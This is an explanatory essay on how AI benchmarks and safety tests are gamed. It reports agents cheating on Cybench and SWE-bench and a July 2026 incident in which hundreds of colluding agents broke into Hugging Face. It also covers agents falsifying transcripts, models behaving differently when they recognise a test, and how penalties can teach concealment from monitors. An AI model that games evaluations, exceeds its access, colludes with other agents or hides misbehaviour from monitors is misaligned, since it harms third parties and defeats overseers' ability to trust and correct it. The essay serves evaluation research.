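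Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote several of these studies, generalizes from them in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that a benchmark's "primary scientific export" is its ranking of models, and that the scores themselves do not carry over even between similar datasets. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) begins by listing the usual complaints about benchmarks, including the one from Goodhart's law. Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks drove progress anyway, and that a science of benchmarks has to explain why.

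The thesis seems right for large differences between models. The nine designs in ImageNot were landmarks spread over about a decade, so their order was fairly easy to reproduce. Salaudeen and Hardt note that the ImageNet order did not carry over cleanly in an earlier study that trained models on smaller and older image collections. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that changing the scoring rule on ImageNet leaves the order mostly intact but affects finer comparisons, such as how far ahead one model is.

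There is also some evidence that competition steered the field towards ImageNet's peculiarities. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models get part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people don't notice and that may be useless elsewhere. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at practical image collections that weren't scraped from the web. A model's ImageNet score predicted its accuracy on each collection better when combined with its average accuracy on the others. Some improvements that helped on these collections, perhaps including better ways of varying the training images, therefore didn't show up in the ImageNet ranking, so even a stable ranking can leave out something a user needs.

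### Why language models are harder to rank

Every design in ImageNot learned from the same images, but language models learn from web text that differs between developers, and outsiders usually don't know what it contains. Some of it may include the test questions themselves, which is called contamination. A developer who carefully removes those questions can still include thousands of similar exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

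They measured its effect on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems. Among models trained with equal amounts of computation, those from after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. It looked as though developers had learned to build much better models with the same amount of computation.

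The researchers then trained every model on the same extra material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead of the newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones very little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

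Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers gave the practice only to copies of the older models. The copies then led the originals by about 9 and 22 points, close to the leads the newer models had held, and these gaps disappeared when both groups received further practice. The second experiment used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage on them in the usual format, where the model never sees the options side by side, but they pulled ahead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. Memorised answers would have helped in either format, so familiarity with multiple-choice questions is the likelier explanation.

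This resembles the chess puzzles in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A customer who needs multiple-choice questions answered is still better off with the practised model, but its score misleads people who read it as a sign of general ability.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal practice would bring back the stable rankings of the ImageNet years. They ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model on the benchmark's own practice material. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. On average, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76 per cent of the time before the training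 and 88 per cent after it.

That is a large improvement, though the test conditions were fairly favorable. The biggest model had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and some of the agreement must come from big models beating small ones everywhere. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method would separate today's leading models. The method also requires training the models, which for closed models needs the developer's permission. And because it measures what a model could do after preparation, a customer who wants to use a model as it comes should still test it that way, as Zhang and colleagues accept.

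Language models also do many different things, so benchmark makers combine dozens or hundreds of tasks into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on whether a third stands.

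Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another break this condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models, here called A, B and C, compete on nine tasks, and then a fourth, D, joins them.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie, with ten wins each over the other models. Adding D puts B ahead by 19 wins to 16, because B beats D on every task while A loses to it on three. The order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. (The paper gives A 17 wins, an error that doesn't affect the result.)

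This also happens in practice. When Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on HELM, a widely used benchmark of this kind, and added the weaker four-fifths, the order at the top changed. Benchmarks that average the scores avoid this problem but have a similar one. Mixing random labels into one task leaves the order of models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. Across 18 multi-task benchmarks, the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more easily such irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking.

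When tasks rank models differently, there may be no single correct order for a benchmark to measure, and whoever chooses and weights the tasks partly determines which model wins. Gaming is not the cause of this problem. Giving every model equal practice on the tasks should help a little, because it makes the rankings agree more.

Hardt is now more pessimistic than the ImageNet results alone would suggest. He writes in his essay that the field got away with its habits "mostly by sheer luck", and that AI judges may be of limited help once new models are as good as the judge. Quanta Magazine's October interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), sums up his opinion of today's benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

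Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, but a hospital or a regulator needs to know whether a model is good enough. That depends on the model's score, and the scores did not carry over to the new test. The best models in the 2019 study would have met a requirement of 80 per cent accuracy on the original ImageNet test, but no model would have met it on the rebuilt one.

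## How are today's AI benchmarks gamed?

Many of today's benchmarks test agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps. An image classifier of the 2010s could only label photographs during a test, but an agent can also look up the answer or interfere with the scoring. Developers have more room for gaming too, because they choose a model's training data and which of its scores to publish. A developer can decide to stop gaming benchmarks, but a model may still cheat against its developer's wishes.

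### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can happen by accident because most benchmarks are public. Someone posts the questions with their solutions, a web crawler copies them, and the developer's filters fail to remove them from the training data. Some benchmark makers protect their files with a password or add a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to find and remove those files. Neither helps once somebody has pasted the questions onto another page.

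Suppose a model can solve a share p of a benchmark's questions without memorised answers, and has memorised the answers to a random share c. It scores p + c(1 − p), because memorising only helps on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. With a tenth of the answers memorised, a model that would otherwise score 60 per cent scores 64, and one that would otherwise score 40 per cent scores 46. If every model has memorised the same share, their ranking stays the same. But the model that scores 64 with a tenth of the answers memorised ranks above a better model that scores 62 with none memorised.

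Letting an agent search the web during the test can have much the same effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with web search found correct answers online to about 3 per cent of benchmark questions.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run them on the same twenty benchmarks. Each will come out ahead on about ten by luck. If each publishes only the ones it won, each can truthfully say that it leads on every benchmark in its announcement.

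The best-known dispute over benchmark gaming concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few developers could privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

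This would help even if all the variants were equally good. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 per cent of their contests. If a model has 1,200 votes against opponents of similar strength, luck typically moves its rating by about 10 points. The more variants a developer tests, the luckier the best one is likely to be:

| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the highest-rated one |
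|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by entering the same model twice under different names. The two ratings came out 17 points apart.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its rules on private testing were public and that any developer could test privately. It also objected that the study's simulation treated the best variant's lead as luck, when some variants really are better. The objection is fair, and the table covers only the part of the lead that is due to luck. That part also shrinks if people keep voting. After another 10,800 votes, a bonus of 20 points falls to about 2, though by then the developer has had its launch-day publicity.

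A fixed benchmark has no such correction because it never adds new questions. The best of the fifty versions in the earlier example would permanently keep the points it gained by luck.

More votes also don't help when a variant really is better at winning votes but not at much else. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta first entered in the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public placed far lower.

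Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent combined. Access to the data matters because, in one of the study's experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a benchmark of similar questions.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

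SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The model's fix must then pass tests that the model never sees. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes and some of the bug reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The score became a standard part of new model announcements.

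By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name that isn't in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't requested. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests covered three that the original programmer had fixed together.

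Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no legitimate fix could pass them, a model could not score above 83.6 per cent without gaming the benchmark, and the leading models were already scoring close to that.

OpenAI also noticed that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

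OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and an AI judge rated how much each answer revealed. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the fault report. Google's model did this for one task given only the task's identification number.

This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much that raised their scores. The stronger argument is that bad tests favor contaminated models. When a test requires a detail that the task doesn't state, a model can hardly pass without remembering the original repair. As models run out of sound tasks to solve, further gains increasingly reflect memory, a clear case of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped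 reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite a finding by the company Datacurve that Claude Opus models had exploited the project's version history in 18 to 25 per cent of their passes on SWE-bench Pro. The models found this help during the test, so it isn't contamination.

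### Why training teaches models to cheat

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the methods that succeeded. If the program checks only the result, a shortcut that produces that result earns the same reward as doing the task as intended.

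Suppose that on a hard task an honest attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a shortcut 90 per cent, and that the model initially takes the shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred. After each round of training, it uses each method in proportion to that method's share of the previous round's successes. The odds of choosing the shortcut then rise ninefold each round, and its share of attempts goes from 1 per cent to 8, then 45, then 88. Real training is more gradual, but it also favours the shortcut. The shortcut's share would not grow on an easy task where honest attempts also succeed 90 per cent of the time, while on a task that is impossible to do honestly, only the shortcut earns a reward.

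Some evidence supports this pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the newest Claude models never took these shortcuts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek had trained that model by reinforcement learning without the usual first stage of imitating worked examples. Models with cheating rates near zero on the benchmark's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, as expected from the arithmetic. Simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 87.7 per cent without making the models less successful.

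*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write code only to satisfy the tests, exploit the tests themselves, or reason openly about fooling the grader. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues identify eight kinds of flaw that recur in agent benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, they audited ten prominent benchmarks and found that most allowed a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. This shows how much cheating is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often models cheat when nobody has asked them to.

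### An audit of 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues measured how often models game Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The tasks come from past competitions for human hackers, and many solutions are online. Evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards institute, had already caught agents looking up solutions.

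The researchers ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 tasks of medium difficulty. Each model tried every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second prohibited searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The third added a warning that the evaluators were watching and would fail any model that cheated. An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, and a program searched them for suspicious actions. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

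When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5 per cent. In 78 of those passes, or 37.1 per cent, the model had cheated, usually by searching the web for the solution. Only 26.1 per cent of all attempts passed without cheating. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which didn't pass any tasks, tried to cheat at least once.

NIST (2025) argues that an unintended solution spoils a benchmark's measurement whenever it violates the evaluator's intent, however the model interpreted its instructions. This applies even where "cheating" may seem a harsh word, as when a model uses a search tool that the evaluators supplied and didn't restrict. NIST adds that loopholes penalise the models that stick most closely to the intent of the instructions.

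Forbidding cheating reduced it considerably. The share of attempts in which a model tried to cheat fell from 33.0 per cent to 18.6 with the plain rule and 8.5 with the threat. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 and then 11, though eight models still had at least one under the threat. Web searching fell steeply, but snooping in the test's own files did not, and seven models that hadn't snooped before began to. In seven cases under the threat, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

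Kouremetis and colleagues cite a stronger result from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. Stricter instructions cut the cheating rate on these tasks from over 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent.

The number of tasks (out of 23) that some of the models passed shows how hard it is to work out their real ability:

| Model | All passes, no rule | Honest passes, no rule | Honest passes, plain rule | Honest passes, threat |
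|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

A model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting only its honest passes can understate its ability. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were honest, but under the plain rule it solved 9 tasks honestly. Across all the models, honest solutions rose from 26.1 to 36.0 per cent of attempts under the plain rule, so the original pass rate of 41.5 per cent exaggerated their ability much less than the original count of honest solutions suggests.

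Counting only honest passes can therefore also mislead. Without a rule, GPT-5.5 looks far stronger than Opus 4.8, by 15 tasks to 8, but with the plain rule, Opus 4.8 leads 20 to 17. The researchers ran each combination only once and warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four tasks or fewer.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. This may be a coincidence, and the later checks should have caught most of the judge's mistakes. The researchers added those checks after noticing that the judge missed cheating in long transcripts, but they didn't measure its accuracy separately before the study.

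Estimates of how common cheating is vary widely, even on the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues note that NIST had found cheating in about 0.3 per cent of Cybench transcripts, and that another team had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful ones. The estimates differ partly because the newer audit counted failed attempts and more kinds of behaviour.

Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute checked tried to cheat at least once on its cybersecurity tests. The institute defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, over 475 runs each. The institute regards its figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some cases. In Kouremetis and colleagues' audit, which had no rule against cheating,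 GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21.7 per cent. Measured rates therefore depend heavily on the tasks, the instructions and the definition of cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a benchmark run at OpenAI led to an attack on another company. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an AI system of unknown origin had broken into some of its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release".

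OpenAI also invited in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

The benchmark was ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some had tasks that were impossible because the vulnerability didn't allow an attack, which the benchmark's makers hadn't realised. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.

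On July 8 one agent started using the store as a message board, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They could generate the correct flag for any task, and as METR understands it, an agent that simply submitted the flag would have passed.

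But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their records and find out how the scorer worked. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that they did it mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers.

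Like the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, the impossible tasks left no honest way to pass. But the pursuit of individual scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others. Many joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task, which METR attributes partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

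METR also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 per cent succeeded in small trials, making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. This undermines audits like the one on Cybench, which depend on transcripts accurately recording what the agent did.

These percentages cover only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they call these agents "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could redact the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

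### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Some newer models cheat much less than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the OpenAI models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page. The others come from news reports of the same results, by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

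| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

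One model cheats nearly eighty times as often as another, and Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. This variation suggests that training on automatic scores does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. Something developers do must make a large difference, though the figures don't show what. Some developers might have fixed the scoring programs they use in training, penalised cheating directly, or trained on tests much like Gray Swan's.

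If it was the last of these, the low rates may not carry over to other work. A published cheating rate is also a measure, and developers now have a reason to lower it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but a model may still behave better when it recognises a test. Thaman's results suggest that a model with a rate near zero on manageable tasks may still cheat on harder ones.

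Even 0.8 per cent is a lot for a widely used model, since it would mean 8,000 cases in a million tasks. A low rate can also rise. In the training example above, the model at first took the shortcut in only 1 per cent of its attempts, but after three rounds with a scorer that accepted the shortcut, it usually took it.

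## Are safety tests and audits gamed too?

Models and their developers can also game safety tests, but in a different way. To score on a benchmark such as Cybench, a model has to produce something, like a captured flag. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. For instance, evaluators might watch whether an agent uses a password that it finds but has no permission to use. The best possible result on such a test is that the model does nothing harmful.

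A clean result like this can mean that the model behaves well everywhere, or only that it behaves well during tests. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model. Eighteen misbehave in 2 per cent of tests, one never misbehaves, and one misbehaves often in real use but never in a test. The last two get perfect scores, so choosing by score gives the developer an even chance of picking the worst of the twenty. This is the harmful case from the earlier mathematics, in which the worst item has the largest measurement error.

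### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software. US regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise this kind of test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during a test. On the road, the American cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

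Repeating the official test would only have produced more passing results. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, where a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Their May 2014 report didn't prove cheating, because real driving differs from laboratory tests, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. California's regulators then made a more controlled comparison by keeping a car on the laboratory rollers and repeating one part of the standard test many times. The emissions climbed. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

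Somebody at Volkswagen wrote that software, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes how a researcher, Ofria, tested evolving computer programs that copy themselves and eliminated any that did so faster than their parents. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying while it lasted. Training a model and discarding the versions that fail a safety test selects in a similar way.

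### Do models recognise tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed it, and quoted its reply to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The evaluators described one of the tests as "somewhat clumsy".

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a more elaborate case. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that its question came from a test and tried to identify it. According to The Decoder, it worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, until it reached BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the key was in BrowseComp's public code. Claude wrote a program to decrypt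 them, and when its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, it found another copy on Hugging Face.

Claude used this recognition to cheat on a capability test, like the agents in the previous section. But a model that can name a benchmark while working on one of its questions might well recognize a safety test too.

Anthropic's newest models appear to recognise tests more often than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models, released in November, as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's technical report on the model. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity,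 and a judge then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety.

A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that recognizing the test shaped a concrete choice, but it doesn't show in which direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse a bribe it would otherwise have taken. It might also decide that the scenario is harmless fiction and take the bribe, or remark on the test and carry on as before. As cheema complains, the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

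### Does recognition change behaviour?

Passing safety tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests. If the tests are representative of real use, its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it failed to recognise are informative. If it recognised 43 per cent of the tests, 570 informative ones remain and the limit rises to about 0.5 per cent. If it recognised 95 per cent, only 50 remain and the limit is about 6 per cent. These higher limits still assume that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use.

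But if recognition has no effect, all 1,000 tests count. To find out whether it does, evaluators can run the same task in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test, as the Californian regulators did. They need many runs of each version, because a model's responses vary from run to run. They also need a control, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, because models sometimes react to small changes in wording.

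*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment with a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt the model into cheating. In some runs, peralice added the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that sentence added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53.

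Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its low rate on the honeypots comes partly from recognising them. The work took a couple of days, the added sentence was tested in only one scenario, and peralice calls it all "very tentative".

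In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied made worse decisions in tests than in similar situations in real use, the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern. They looked at long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a false purpose moved its success rate in the opposite direction from the correct one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

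This makes sense if models try to do whatever they think a test rewards. An agent that believes a test measures persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. This explanation may also reconcile the two findings, since peralice's sentence telling the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour was a strong hint about the test's purpose.

The training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, provides more evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve the model's abilities. Over that stage, the share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although none of the training tasks were safety tests. The model's rate of misbehaviour showed no clear overall change in the test they followed most closely.

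They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, or reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor a task. It moved in different directions between the end of that stage and the released model. In one test, where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent of runs and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8. In another, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7. The second result isn't clear evidence that safety training worked, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

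### How a penalty can favour concealment

Hochberg argues that punishing the misbehaviour a monitor detects can teach an AI model to hide it. He bases this on a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning. On each task, the AI can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a way the monitor is less likely to notice, but some tasks are impossible to do honestly.

Consider an example with invented numbers. A success earns a reward of 1, honest work costs 0.3 in effort, cheating costs 0.05, and concealing it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating but only 30 per cent of concealed cheating. At first, nothing happens when it catches something. The developer then introduces a penalty, so that cheating the monitor catches earns no reward. The average payoffs are:

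| Action | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. The penalty does some good, because honest work then earns the most on tasks the model knows it can solve. On impossible tasks, concealed cheating now earns the most. If the model isn't sure whether a task is possible, it does better to cheat and conceal it whenever it puts the chance that the task is impossible above about 14 per cent.

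The model still cheats on every impossible task, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 90 to 30 per cent, so it looks to the developer as if the model is cheating less.

In general, concealed cheating beats open cheating whenever d_O − d_K > c, where d_O and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating and c is the extra cost of concealment. To stop cheating on impossible tasks, the monitor must catch more than 1 − c − k of concealed cheating (90 per cent in the example), where k is the cost of cheating. A fine on top of the lost reward can also work. In the example it must be more than twice the reward, assuming the monitor never flags honest behaviour by mistake. But the developer can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's detections, because it depends on how much the monitor misses.

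Hochberg prefers to repair whatever rewards cheating, for example by fixing a flawed scoring program, so that the model gains nothing by concealment. But developers can only repair the flaws they know about, and they learn about many of them from the same monitors. Another remedy is to reward the model for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would need to check some of the reports so that the model doesn't use them to avoid difficult work.

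Hochberg suggests testing whether a penalty has worked by using a second monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions. Suppose 10 per cent of runs contain concealed cheating, and the training monitor catches 30 per cent of those runs while the second monitor catches 80 per cent. The first then flags 3 per cent of all runs and the second flags 8 per cent. If the penalty had ended the cheating, both would flag none. The comparison fails if the second monitor also misses the model's concealed cheating, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a check.

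Several experiments fit the theory. Hochberg describes one by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the penalised model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. But none of the experiments measured the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's formulas, so they don't test the theory's exact conditions.

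Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which developers had penalised coding models using a probe, a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The models could see one test of their code but not the others. A model that passes the visible test much more often than the full set has probably written code just to satisfy the visible one, though this doesn't prove deliberate cheating.

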